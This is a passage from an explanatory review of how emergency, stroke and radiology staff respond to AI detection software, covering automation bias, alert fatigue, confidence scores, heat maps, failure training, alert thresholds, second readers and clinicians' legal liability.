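The studies also disagree partly because they tested different kinds of AI error. False marks did no harm to the British readers, but wrong grades misled even the very experienced radiologists in Cologne. An expert can often see why a mark is wrong by looking at the spot it flags, whereas checking a grade means grading the whole mammogram again. An LVO alert is more like a mark if it opens on the flagged artery, and more like a grade if it shows only "suspected LVO" on a phone. The Munich residents also show that a mark is easy to dismiss only for someone who knows what normal anatomy looks like.

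All the experiments that reported the AI's errors had far more of them than a working hospital would see. By contrast, RAPID CTA was wrong on 22 of 176 patients (one in eight) in the Korean comparison of LVO products, and Aidoc's tool in Sweden was wrong on fewer than 2% of the scans it processed. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results. Readers who see frequent errors may grow suspicious, as the radiographers did, and so follow fewer of them than they would in practice, where a wrong output might come after a hundred correct ones.

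The high error rates make the headline figures unsuitable for estimating how many patients come to harm. MASAI, the trial that Sánchez reviews, randomised almost 106,000 Swedish women. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group. Any automation bias in the trial did not cancel this benefit.

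No patient's care depended on the answers in the reader experiments, which could also skew the results in either direction. Readers may have taken less trouble, or they may have searched more thoroughly than on a busy shift because they were told exactly what to look for. They also had no reason to fear blame for a mistake. Two of the radiologists in Munich said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding that the AI had marked, even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences. Another reader said that a positive AI result unsettled referring doctors, who wanted the radiologist to justify disagreeing. Experienced readers who resist false findings in an experiment may therefore act on more of them at work.

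For a given hospital, the net effect on detection depends on how often the tool finds the blockage. Let *s* be the tool's sensitivity, *g* the percentage points that readers gain on the blockages it flags, and *l* the points they lose on those it misses. Then:

**change in readers' sensitivity = s × g − (1 − s) × l**

Nobody has measured *l* for LVO. Suppose it were 32 points, as in the British mammography experiment. A tool that finds 87% of LVOs, the average in the pooled CTA studies, misses 13%, and a 32-point loss on those would lower readers' overall sensitivity by about 4 points. A 5-point gain on the LVOs it flags would offset that, and the results from NHS clinicians suggest that such a gain is realistic.

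The same software could help a radiologist find more M1 clots but make them miss more M2 clots. RAPID CTA found 40% of M2 clots in the Korean study, so the 32-point loss would apply to the other 60%, lowering sensitivity by about 19 points overall. A radiologist who already finds 80% of M2 clots unaided can gain at most 20 points on the flagged ones, or 8 points overall. Even in that best case, the radiologist's sensitivity for M2 clots would fall from 80% to about 69%.

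## How do emergency and stroke teams respond to AI advice?

Unlike any of the mammogram readers, the emergency physician in the example may receive the software's output before a radiologist has opened the scan, while checking a drug dose and answering a nurse. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, cite older research which found that people rely on automation more, and check it less, when they are short of time and have a lot on their minds. They also note that on a Turkish night shift, a general practitioner or a trainee may be the only doctor available to read an X-ray.

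The emergency physician has one advantage over the radiologist, which is having examined the patient. Most experiments replace the patient with a line or two of text, so they are a poor guide to how well emergency physicians use what they learn from the examination.

### Emergency clinicians reading head CTs

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)*, Novak, Shah and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 NHS staff: 15 emergency clinicians, ten general radiologists and five radiographers. Each read 150 non-contrast head CTs from an emergency department, first alone and then, after a two-week gap, with qER, a commercial program that lists the abnormalities it finds and marks them on the images. Neuroradiologists had judged that 98 of the 150 scans showed a critical abnormality, such as a bleed, a probable infarct (tissue dead from lack of blood)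 or a skull fracture.

With qER, the readers' sensitivity rose from 83% to 90%, and their specificity fell from 84% to 79%. The emergency clinicians' sensitivity rose from 81% to 88%, about the same as that of radiologists working alone. The readers mostly became more willing to call a scan abnormal. As a group, they did not become significantly better at telling abnormal scans from normal ones across all possible cut-offs. Novak and colleagues think the marks prompted readers to look again at areas they might have missed, but that readers could not dismiss enough of the false marks.

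Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many scans are abnormal, which in the experiment was about two-thirds. If one in ten were abnormal, the same changes would lead readers of 1,000 scans to find seven more abnormal scans and wrongly call about 50 more normal ones abnormal. Seven extra detections may well justify 50 extra calls to a radiologist, but they would be worth less if no radiologist were available and the emergency doctor acted on every extra abnormal reading.

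The study has no separate results for scans that qER got wrong, but readers' results on the findings it handled poorly give some indication of how they respond to its errors. qER detected only 58% of bleeds within the brain tissue and 65% of those in the brain's fluid-filled spaces, and readers became no better at detecting either kind with its help. It may have flagged some of these bleeds under another label, since it did well on bleeding overall. Its specificity for infarcts was only 70%, and the readers' specificity for infarcts fell when they used it. The readers seem to have adopted the program's mistakes there, though it is hard to be sure without scan-by-scan results.

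All the readers read the scans without the AI first, so practice may explain part of the gain in sensitivity. They worked at a computer over several weeks and knew only what was written about each patient on the request form. Emergency clinicians might have dismissed more of the false marks if they had examined the patient, or fewer if they had a full waiting room. Three of the contributors work for Qure.ai, which makes qER.

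### Correct alerts for collapsed lungs

Cırıl and colleagues tested how doctors respond to AI as a *second reader*, whose opinion arrives after the doctor has formed a view. In April 2026, 231 doctors from Turkish emergency departments looked at 20 chest X-rays online. Half the doctors were general practitioners, and the rest were emergency medicine trainees and specialists. Ten of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and five of those had subtle signs. For each X-ray, the doctors first answered whether they suspected a pneumothorax. They then saw the same image with the output of a commercial AI product and answered whether they would order a chest CT.

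The AI's output raised the share of doctors' responses in favour of a CT from 8% to 27% overall, and from 16% to 51% for the subtle cases. Of 339 responses in which a doctor had missed a subtle pneumothorax, 211 (62%) changed to a request for a CT after the alert. Specialists shifted towards CT at least as much as their juniors on these cases. Most of the doctors (81%) thought that this kind of AI could reduce unnecessary CTs, although they had favoured CT more often after seeing its output.

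The experiment cannot show what happens when the AI is wrong, as Cırıl and colleagues acknowledge, because every output the doctors saw was correct. The large shift towards the AI is good for patients with a subtle pneumothorax, but automation bias would produce the same shift. A doctor who orders a CT because of a correct mark might have ordered one just as readily because of a false mark.

In the remaining 128 of the 339 responses, the doctor had missed the pneumothorax, saw a correct alert and still did not ask for a CT. Some of these doctors may have rejected the alert, while others may have accepted it but decided that they could treat the patient without a CT. The questionnaire could not separate the two groups.

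The study also counted anyone who first answered that a pneumothorax was present as not wanting a CT, which made the starting figure artificially low. In 30% of responses, the two answers contradicted each other. Without those responses, the overall figure rose from 11.5% to 16.7%, and the figure for subtle cases rose by 19 percentage points instead of 35. The reported effect is therefore believable in direction but not in size.

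Australian doctors also did better with AI. In a study for Macquarie University, Lyell, Dinh and colleagues (2025) gave 200 emergency doctors 18 written cases with chest X-rays. According to The Medical Republic's *AI boosts emergency doctors’ accuracy on chest x-rays*, AI support improved diagnostic accuracy by 5.9% and treatment decisions by 3.2%. Senior resident medical officers, who are still fairly junior, improved most, by 11.8%. Cırıl and colleagues note that the AI did not always guide the doctors correctly. The overall averages do not show how often it misled them.

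### When the advice is wrong

Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, examined correct and incorrect AI advice separately. They asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge from photographs whether the skin around a wound was macerated (softened by moisture). The participants first worked without help, then made 1,338 decisions with recommendations from a neural network, some of them incorrect.

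Correct recommendations made the participants more accurate, and incorrect ones made them less accurate. It was unclear whether introducing the AI had helped overall. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education, describes the fall in accuracy as "significantly below baseline performance", which matches the direction of the original result.

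In their review, Liu and colleagues also write that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable, but ten is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities. It seems to compare participants who received correct advice with those who received incorrect advice. Participants would produce this ratio if, for example, they were right 50% of the time with incorrect advice and 91% of the time with correct advice, which is still a very large effect. By comparison, longer work experience had an odds ratio of 1.9, and a good score on the unaided photographs had one of 2.4. Participants' trust in AI made no significant difference, so asking staff whether they trust a tool may be a poor way to identify those it could mislead.

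Kücking's *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, an earlier paper on the same task, reports that participants knew they would receive recommendations but had not been told these could be wrong. A stroke team should at least know that AI advice can be wrong. Judging a photograph of a wound is also very different from treating a stroke, because there is no patient to examine and no time pressure. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice misleads physicians and nurses outside radiology, but the size of the effect is probably different for a CTA.

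AI advice can also make people less accurate on average, even when right and wrong advice are counted together. After receiving AI feedback, radiography students in an experiment by Rainey and colleagues became 3.4 percentage points less accurate on X-rays that showed an abnormality. However, the AI in that experiment was unusually poor.

### What happened to treatment times

Studies of stroke services have mostly measured how fast patients moved through the hospital, which is easier to count than how staff made decisions. The best-known trial, reported in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023), took place at four thrombectomy centres in Houston. The centres switched on software that sent automated LVO alerts to clinicians' phones, each at a different time and in random order. The time from a patient's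 arrival to the start of thrombectomy fell by about 11 minutes.

Those patients were already at a hospital that could treat them, but the woman in the example is not, so the important decision is whether to transfer her. *CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) studied that decision at two Catalan hospitals, 30 to 60 minutes by road from the thrombectomy centre. A stroke neurologist at the centre assessed each patient by video link and decided whether to transfer them. From late 2023, the neurologist also received the output of the Methinks Stroke Suite, which looks for LVOs on non-contrast CT and CTA.

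The investigators hoped the software would make some CTAs unnecessary. They encouraged neurologists to transfer a patient without one if the plain CT gave a "high probability" of LVO and the patient seemed likely to benefit from thrombectomy. They then compared 136 patients transferred while the software was in use with 129 transferred before.

Transfer decisions were no faster. The median time from arrival to the ambulance request was 59 minutes before and 61 minutes after. Adjusted for differences between the patients, the later group was 2.4 minutes faster (95% confidence interval, 6.2 minutes faster to 4.5 minutes slower). The share of patients in the hospitals' stroke registry who were transferred stayed at 37%.

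The time from arrival at the first hospital to the start of thrombectomy fell by 31 minutes, but probably not because of the alerts. The share of patients who had a CTA at the local hospital rose from 28% to 81% as local radiology departments gained wider access to CTA, so the thrombectomy centre repeated the imaging in 42% of patients instead of 79%. Olive-Gadea and colleagues attribute the time saved mainly to this change. Disability at 90 days was similar in both groups. If each hour saved raises the share of patients who are independent by 5.2 percentage points, as estimated earlier, 31 minutes would raise it by less than 3 points, which is too small a difference to detect in a study with 111 thrombectomies.

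The neurologists were allowed to act on the software's reading of a plain CT, but they seem to have done so rarely. Olive-Gadea and colleagues suggest that they preferred findings they could see for themselves. A plain-CT prediction came as "high" or "low" with nothing to check it against, whereas after a CTA alert the neurologist could look at the artery. This explanation is plausible, though the neurologists may simply have ordered CTAs because CTAs had become easier to get. Either way, they deferred to the software far less than some of the reader experiments might lead one to expect. These specialists could see and question the patient, and the result may not hold for a hospital where an emergency physician sees the output alone.

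Olive-Gadea and colleagues count the Houston trial among the larger studies that have not replicated the gains of small early ones, which seems harsh because the trial did find a gain. They argue more convincingly that some of the time saved may come from the application for sharing images and messages that usually accompanies the alerts. The Catalan hospitals already had such a system, so they had less to gain.

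A hospital that has bought an AI tool cannot assume that its staff consult it. A large English cohort study, *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (2025), reported higher thrombectomy rates at hospitals with an AI stroke suite. Olive-Gadea and colleagues point out that many of the comparison hospitals also had access to AI, and that staff in the intervention group used it for only 53% of the patients they assessed.

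### What "low probability" meant in Catalonia

Some patients in CATalyze-AI had a thrombectomy although the software had rated an LVO as improbable.

| Scan | Thrombectomy after a "high probability" result | Thrombectomy after a "low probability" result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-contrast CT | 41 of 62 (66%) | 20 of 69 (29%) |
| CTA | 36 of 54 (67%) | 14 of 54 (26%) |

The software gave only two results, "high" or "low" probability, and the investigators do not state the score that separated them. "Low" is therefore equivalent to no alert. The 29% would look alarming if "low" meant an estimate of perhaps 5% or 10%, but the software gave no such estimate for it to contradict.

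The 29% figure covers only patients whom a neurologist had chosen to transfer, usually because their symptoms were worrying, so it is not the chance that any patient with no alert needs a thrombectomy. The table leaves out patients with a "low" result who stayed at the local hospital. If there were 200 of them and none needed a thrombectomy, the share treated would be 20 out of 269, or 7%.

Of the 61 patients who had a thrombectomy after a plain-CT prediction, 20 (33%) had a "low" result. For CTA, it was 14 of 50 (28%). If the hospitals had transferred only patients with a "high" result, they would have kept back all of these patients. Some of the "low" results may have been technically correct, because thrombectomy is not limited to LVOs and 14 of the 136 patients had a blockage in a smaller artery, but those patients would still have missed the treatment.

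These are also among the few real counts of clinicians acting against stroke software. Of the 131 transferred patients with a plain-CT prediction, 69 (53%) were transferred despite a "low" result. The 53% is not an override rate, because nobody knows how many patients with "low" results the neurologists did not transfer. Neurologists also transferred some patients for reasons other than a suspected LVO, such as a minor stroke that might get worse. Still, 20 of those 69 patients had a thrombectomy, so the neurologists were right to look beyond the software's result.

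### False alerts and tired staff

*Alert fatigue* is a slower or weaker response to alerts after many false ones. It counteracts automation bias, because a doctor who has learned to distrust the tool is less likely to follow a wrong alert, but that doctor may also leave a correct one unread.

The number of false alerts a stroke team receives depends on which scans the hospital sends to the software. The two Catalan hospitals produced 872 scans labelled as suspected stroke in about 15 months, but the registry recorded only 423 stroke assessments. So the software analysed many scans from patients who never had a formal stroke assessment, and few of those patients are likely to have had an LVO.

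If 11% of the 872 scans came from patients with an LVO, and the software performed on plain CT as its manufacturer reports (87.2% sensitivity and 87.7% specificity), it would have raised roughly 84 correct alerts and 95 false ones. That is one or two false alerts a week. But a thrombectomy specialist may receive alerts from 20 hospitals instead of two, and would then get about 15 false ones a week, some of them at night. This specialist is the person most likely to tire of the alerts, and the system depends most on their attention.

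This is a prediction of how many alerts staff would get, not a measurement of how they respond. The experiments with emergency doctors were too short to show fatigue. CATalyze-AI ran for longer, but it measured the time to a transfer request rather than the time to open an alert. Olive-Gadea and colleagues accept that habits might change with longer use.

False bleed alerts also take up reading time. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reports an average sensitivity of 89.9% and specificity of 95.1% for commercial products. If 70 of 1,000 head CTs showed a bleed, these products would raise 63 correct alerts and 46 false ones. If each false alert took the radiologist an extra minute, the total would be 46 minutes per 1,000 scans. That is a small amount over weeks of work, but a third of the teleradiologists in the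 survey described earlier thought the time lost to false alerts outweighed the benefits. They may also have been counting the interruption. An alert that moves a normal scan to the top of the queue also makes another patient wait.

In the experiment by Novak and colleagues, average reading time fell from 192 seconds to 173 with AI. This does not show whether false marks slow readers down, because the readers were seeing the same scans for the second time and the average includes all the scans on which qER was right. A false mark could easily add a minute to one scan while the average over 150 scans fell.

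### The study that NICE could not find

NICE's assessors found no study of how accurately professionals read stroke scans with the software's help. Later studies have partly filled this gap. Nagaratnam and colleagues measured this accuracy for CTA, although on a few scans selected to suit the product. Novak and colleagues ran a similar study of bleeds and other findings on plain CT, with more readers and more scans. Both were reader studies, so nobody had to treat the patients afterwards.

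The gap seems to remain in routine stroke care. Olive-Gadea and colleagues planned to measure diagnostic accuracy in CATalyze-AI but gave up because many patients who were not transferred never had a definite diagnosis of whether an artery was blocked. The English cohort study lacked data on workflow and imaging protocols. Research on bleed-detection software has a similar weakness, since only about a fifth of the studies Weissflog and colleagues collected were prospective.

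The main obstacle to studying how clinicians respond to the software is that some patients are never fully diagnosed. A thrombectomy centre finds out whether the patients it receives have a clot, but patients who stay at the local hospital after a plain CT may go home without having their arteries imaged. A network that performed a CTA on every patient with a suspected stroke could study this properly by comparing an expert panel's readings with the software's flags and the clinicians' original decisions.

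## What helps staff catch the tool's errors without losing its benefits?

Clinicians can follow a tool when it is wrong (automation bias) or reject it when it is right (algorithmic aversion). The radiology societies' joint statement, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, lists both. A remedy for one can easily make the other worse.

In some groups of clinicians, rejecting good AI advice is a much more common mistake than accepting bad advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports a web-based experiment with dermatologists. On 1,384 occasions, the dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, but the dermatologists failed to switch to the right answer on 1,245 of them (90%). On 569 other occasions, the dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong, and they gave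 up the right answer on 82 (14%). Telling these dermatologists to be more sceptical of AI would probably have made their answers less accurate.

### A warning that halves wrong deference

Suppose a group of hospitals scans 10,000 patients with suspected stroke, of whom 1,000 have an LVO. With a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%, the software raises 870 true alerts and 450 false ones, and misses 130 LVOs. Staff go along with 40% of its wrong outputs and dismiss 2% of its true alerts. The hospitals then add a notice to the application saying that the AI makes mistakes. Wrong deference falls by half, to 20%, but staff now dismiss 10% of true alerts. (All four percentages about staff are invented.)

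| | Before the notice | After the notice |
|---|---|---|
| LVOs the tool missed and staff also let pass | 52 | 26 |
| True alerts that staff dismissed | 17 | 87 |
| Total LVOs delayed | 69 | 113 |
| Needless transfers after false alerts | 180 | 90 |

If an experiment measured only wrong deference, the notice would look like a success, even though 44 more patients with an LVO would wait for treatment. If each waited an hour, about 2.3 more people would lose their independence, at the 5.2 points used earlier. Avoiding 90 transfers would preserve independence for about 0.9 people, at the illustrative 1 point each.

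With these values, the notice helps only if it raises the dismissal of true alerts by less than about 5 percentage points. The margin is narrow because there are nearly seven true alerts for every LVO the tool misses. Where LVO is rarer, false alerts make up a larger share of all alerts, so the notice looks better.

### A first reading before the output

Clinicians who decide on an answer before seeing the software's have something to compare it with. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier research in which prompts to do this reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least in one-off decisions. It also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three such prompts all failed, particularly among participants who did not much enjoy effortful thinking.

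Results from medical imaging are also unsettled. In a mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, readers followed an incorrect suggested grade about a third of the time, whether or not they had already chosen their own.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Experts abandoned a correct first estimate after wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Some experts would probably have changed their estimates after two weeks even without advice, so the 7% may be a little high.

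*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, tested whether clinicians do better when they see the AI's opinion before or after making their own assessment. Those who saw it first scored 85% on diagnostic cases, those who saw it second scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%. Chance could explain the 3-point gap, but the AI-first group did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. These results are weaker evidence against having clinicians make their own assessment first than they appear, because the AI alone scored 87%, and anything that led clinicians to rely on it would tend to raise their scores. Relying on stroke software in the same way would lower their scores on M2 clots, most of which it misses.

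The largest trial to use a first reading without AI is MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial. Its radiologists read each mammogram without the AI's marks and then with them, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026). AI-supported screening reduced the reading workload by almost half, so the sequence is practical in a busy service. But no group saw the marks first, so the order may have contributed nothing to the result.

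Writing down a diagnosis may not be enough to stop a wrong AI result from changing a patient's care. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents changed the patient's management to fit a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of the cases where they classified the breast image correctly. A stroke physician should therefore note the intended action along with the probability, for example "50%, calling the thrombectomy centre whatever the software shows".

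That note takes a few seconds, and the physician can write it while the patient is in the scanner. Holding back the alert until somebody has read the scan would cause a much longer delay. In older figures from *How to Improve the Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke by Modern Technologies*, Viz had an average processing time of 5 minutes, compared with 32 minutes for the hospital's usual notification. Losing those 27 minutes would mean a loss of about 2.3 points of independence per patient with an LVO. The loss could be greater elsewhere. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, the bleed software took 12 minutes on average and the radiologists took 71.

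### Confidence scores and error rates

Clinicians can still accept a tool's errors when it displays a confidence score meant to show which outputs to doubt. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells using a model that displayed its uncertainty. They agreed with its wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Explaining why the model was uncertain shifted their confidence in the right direction in some types of case. The experiment was small and had no comparison group working without the scores, so it does not establish whether the scores reduced errors.

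A confidence score also helps only if the tool's errors tend to come with low confidence. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* examined this for bleeds on plain CT. Sending every result with a confidence below 60% to a radiologist would have added 73 scans, about 2.5% of the total, and reduced the missed bleeds from 19 to 16. Reading about 24 extra scans to find one more bleed is worthwhile. But the other 16 misses all came with higher confidence, so a doctor who had learned to check results above 60% less carefully would have been less careful with those.

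For LVO alerts, the strength of the asymmetry is worth showing, since most of RAPID CTA's weaker alerts in the Korean study were wrong.

A simpler warning would give staff the tool's local error rates. Scaringi and colleagues propose telling staff what share of alerts is false, but apparently no trial has tested how this affects decisions. On its own, that figure could have the same effect as the notice in the example above, because staff who hear that two alerts in three are false have a reason to ignore the one that is right. It would be safer to tell them about missed clots as well: "One alert in three is right. The tool misses more than half of M2 clots." Each hospital would need to use its own numbers.

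### Explanations and heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's answer, so a reader can see whether the AI relied on something sensible. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues published the best-known test of this idea in *JAMA* in 2023. According to Miliard in *JAMA research*, hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged the causes of acute respiratory failure in nine written cases with chest X-rays. Two cases came without AI. Six included a model's predictions, and in three of those the model was deliberately biased. Some clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

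AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that clinicians were 73% accurate without AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the biased model lowered their accuracy to 61.7%, or 63.9% when its predictions came with explanations. That 2-point difference could be due to chance. The explanations did no visible harm, but clinicians who had them were still about 9 points less accurate than without AI.

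Later results are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The improvement from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

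Heat maps did much better in the mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues. AuntMinnieEurope reports that they cut the rate at which readers followed a wrong grade from 36% to 18% when the AI came first, and from 34% to 17% when it came second. The least experienced readers gained most. These results call for caution because the heat maps always came in the third and last session, after the same six radiologists had already read the mammograms twice. The investigators had also altered the grades by hand, while the heat maps presumably came from the unaltered model, so a mismatch between the two may have revealed the error. A real tool's heat map will often fit its mistaken grade.

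Written explanations can also mislead, but some improve accuracy. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 US radiologists on 20 cases with CT or MRI images. Some worked alone, and the rest saw the output of GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three formats. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone, while a diagnosis without an explanation and a ranked list of five diagnoses brought no significant gain.

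But the reasoning did not make radiologists better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. They followed 30% of these when they saw the reasoning and 25% to 31% when they saw only an answer. Part of the benefit may have come from the model itself, which was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. In cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was not significant. The list of five was harmful, since radiologists followed its first suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where that suggestion was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues had thought a list might encourage readers to consider alternatives.

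The reasoning was about 189 words long and would take about 45 seconds to read. A stroke physician could better use that time to examine the artery on the scan. The most useful explanation for an LVO alert is probably a link that opens the original images at the flagged vessel.

### Training on the tool's failures

Failure training shows staff real examples of the tool's mistakes so that they can recognise others. It adds no time to stroke care. Pesapane and colleagues recommend it, as does *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, which describes young pathologists as the most vulnerable to over-reliance. Liu and colleagues suggest giving students cases with plausible but wrong AI diagnoses and having them find the flaw. These recommendations are sensible, but there is little trial evidence for them. Kim and colleagues showed their Munich readers five correct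 examples before the experiment, and it would be easy to repeat the study with five errors instead.

Everyday use of a tool is a poor way to learn to catch its errors. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive results at first and 12% by the second year, though some still rejected half and others accepted nearly all. The rejection rate may have fallen because they learned that the software was usually right or because they checked its results less carefully.

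Follow-up scans do not settle whether the radiologist or the software was right. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the software had not flagged, radiologists and software agreed that 54% of later scans within 30 days showed no clot. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment may have dissolved some of the clots. Staff who never find out the final diagnosis will struggle to learn when to trust the tool.

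Training cases for a stroke team should include the tool's errors on clots in M2 and the basilar artery, a narrowed artery, a bypass and a scan with poor dye timing. They should also include correct alerts that look doubtful at first glance, because staff who saw only errors would learn to expect them and dismiss too many true alerts. The hospital should test staff afterwards on both kinds of case.

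### Changing the alert threshold

Moving the cut-off does not depend on staff vigilance. Taib and colleagues concluded from their mammography experiment that developers should consider how the AI affects readers when setting the cut-off, because its misses harmed readers' performance more than its false marks did. For LVO, this would favour a looser cut-off, which flags more scans. The table uses the sensitivity and specificity that Ha and colleagues measured at four RAPID CTA settings to estimate results for the same 10,000 patients as before.

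| Sensitivity | Specificity | LVOs missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 99% | 250 | 90 |
| 83% | 89% | 170 | 990 |
| 87% | 85% | 130 | 1,350 |
| 91% | 81% | 90 | 1,710 |

Each step from the second row down finds 40 more LVOs and adds 360 false alerts, so 10% of the added alerts are correct. This is far above the 1% threshold for asking a specialist to read the scan, but below the 16% threshold for a transfer when a reading is an hour away. A looser setting therefore suits a hospital where an alert leads to a reading, but not one where an alert alone is enough to start a transfer.

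False alerts add a modest amount of reading time. Weissflog and colleagues cite a study of bleed-detection software in which a false alert added a median of 74 seconds to the reading. At that rate, 360 more false alerts would add about seven hours across 10,000 patients. Alert fatigue is the greater risk. If the product allows it, a hospital could limit fatigue by having strong alerts ring the phone and weak ones only move the scan up the reading queue.

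Loosening the cut-off still leaves 90 LVOs without an alert, and staff who have heard that the tool is now more sensitive may search those scans less carefully.

### A second reader

A second reader with limited time can review only the cases where the first reader and the tool disagree, but this will not catch the errors they share. In the running example, the tool misses 130 LVOs. If the first reader, working alone, misses 20% of LVOs, and the two make their errors independently, both will miss 26 of the 130, and the other 104 will show up as disagreements.

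Automation bias reduces that number. Suppose that seeing no alert lowers the reader's sensitivity by 32 percentage points, as it did for the British mammogram readers. The reader then misses 52% of the 130, or 68 patients. Forty-two LVOs that would have gone to the second reader no longer do, because the first reader now agrees with the tool's result. Shared causes of error, such as good collaterals that hide a clot from both the tool and the reader, would raise the 68 further.

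*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) suggests that this kind of error may be the hardest to remove. Among its 51 participants, over-reliance on the AI appeared to affect 15.6% of readings. The figure fell to 7.8% when the investigators dropped ambiguous images and had independent radiologists establish the right answers. In all the remaining cases, the AI had missed a finding and the participant had accepted its result, so a second reader who saw only disagreements would have caught none of these errors.

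Agreement with the tool can also make a doctor more confident than the evidence warrants. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) cites research in which practitioners favoured AI output that matched their own judgement, a form of confirmation bias.

Breast screening offers the best data on how much work second readers add. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* modelled replacing one of two human readers with AI. Total reading time fell by 32%, but the number of scans needing a further human decision rose by 60%. Detection reached 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women whether sites sent every suspected cancer for that further decision or only the disagreements. This supports reviewing only disagreements, although under both policies nobody rechecked mammograms that the reader and the AI had both classed as normal.

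People may find it easier to contradict software than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second radiologists had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI rather than a person.

Rereading a random sample of the scans on which the tool and the reader agree would show how often both miss an LVO, but it would help few patients. In the example, they agree that there is no LVO on roughly 8,600 scans, including 68 on which both missed one. A 5% sample would be 430 scans and would include only three or four of the missed LVOs. Rereading the same number of scans from unflagged patients with severe signs would find far more. A hospital needs a small random sample for its audit, and second readings chosen on clinical grounds to catch missed LVOs in current patients.

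During a stroke, the second reading should happen while staff prepare for transfer, since even a ten-minute wait reduces an LVO patient's independence by about 0.9 points.

### An alert on a phone before anyone has read the scan

Most of these experiments gave a reader the image and the AI's output together, but LVO software often works differently. In *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow*, the radiologist, stroke neurologist and thrombectomy specialist could all open the result on a phone. The alert is useful because it arrives before the report, so hiding it until someone has read the scan would remove that benefit.

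The physician at the bedside can still form a view before seeing the software's result, because the examination comes before the scan. The thrombectomy specialist can't, but can ask what signs the patient has before opening the images, then scroll through the unmarked CTA before turning on the software's marks. This adds almost no time, because the specialist has to look at the arteries anyway.

The alert message has little room, so it should contain only the flagged side and artery, the strength of the alert, a statement that nobody has reported the scan, and a link to the full CTA. Adding a paragraph of reasoning or a general warning about AI errors might make a tired specialist slower to respond to a true alert.

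None of this helps when the tool raises no alert, because staff then get no message with a score, heat map or caution. Patients like the woman with the M2 clot depend on the physician's own estimate, unless the hospital requires an urgent human reading of every CTA done for severe stroke signs.

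## Who is responsible, and are clinicians who override protected?

Suppose the physician had waited for the morning report because the AI raised no alert, and the woman had permanently lost her speech. If she sued, the court would apply ordinary negligence law. Broadly, she would have to prove that the physician was at fault, that she suffered harm, and that the fault caused the harm. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, a review of Romanian practice, lists the same elements for a radiologist who works with AI.

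Fault means falling below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor in the same position. Under the English rule from *Bolam* (1957), a doctor usually meets that standard by doing what a responsible body of doctors would have done, as long as the practice has a logical basis. American courts also rely on expert witnesses to establish what a competent doctor would do.

A wrong answer is therefore not enough to prove negligence. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* distinguishes understandable failures to notice an abnormality from negligent ones, and notes that the difference is hard to explain to a jury. It quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who said that once somebody points out an abnormality, jurors can see it too and find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it.

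### Following a wrong output, or rejecting a right one

A physician who waited because the software found nothing would have a poor defence, since the FDA has told providers that these tools cannot rule out an LVO and the woman's signs were severe. The defence would be stronger if the physician had asked for an urgent reading and not received one, because the fault might then lie with the hospital's on-call arrangements.

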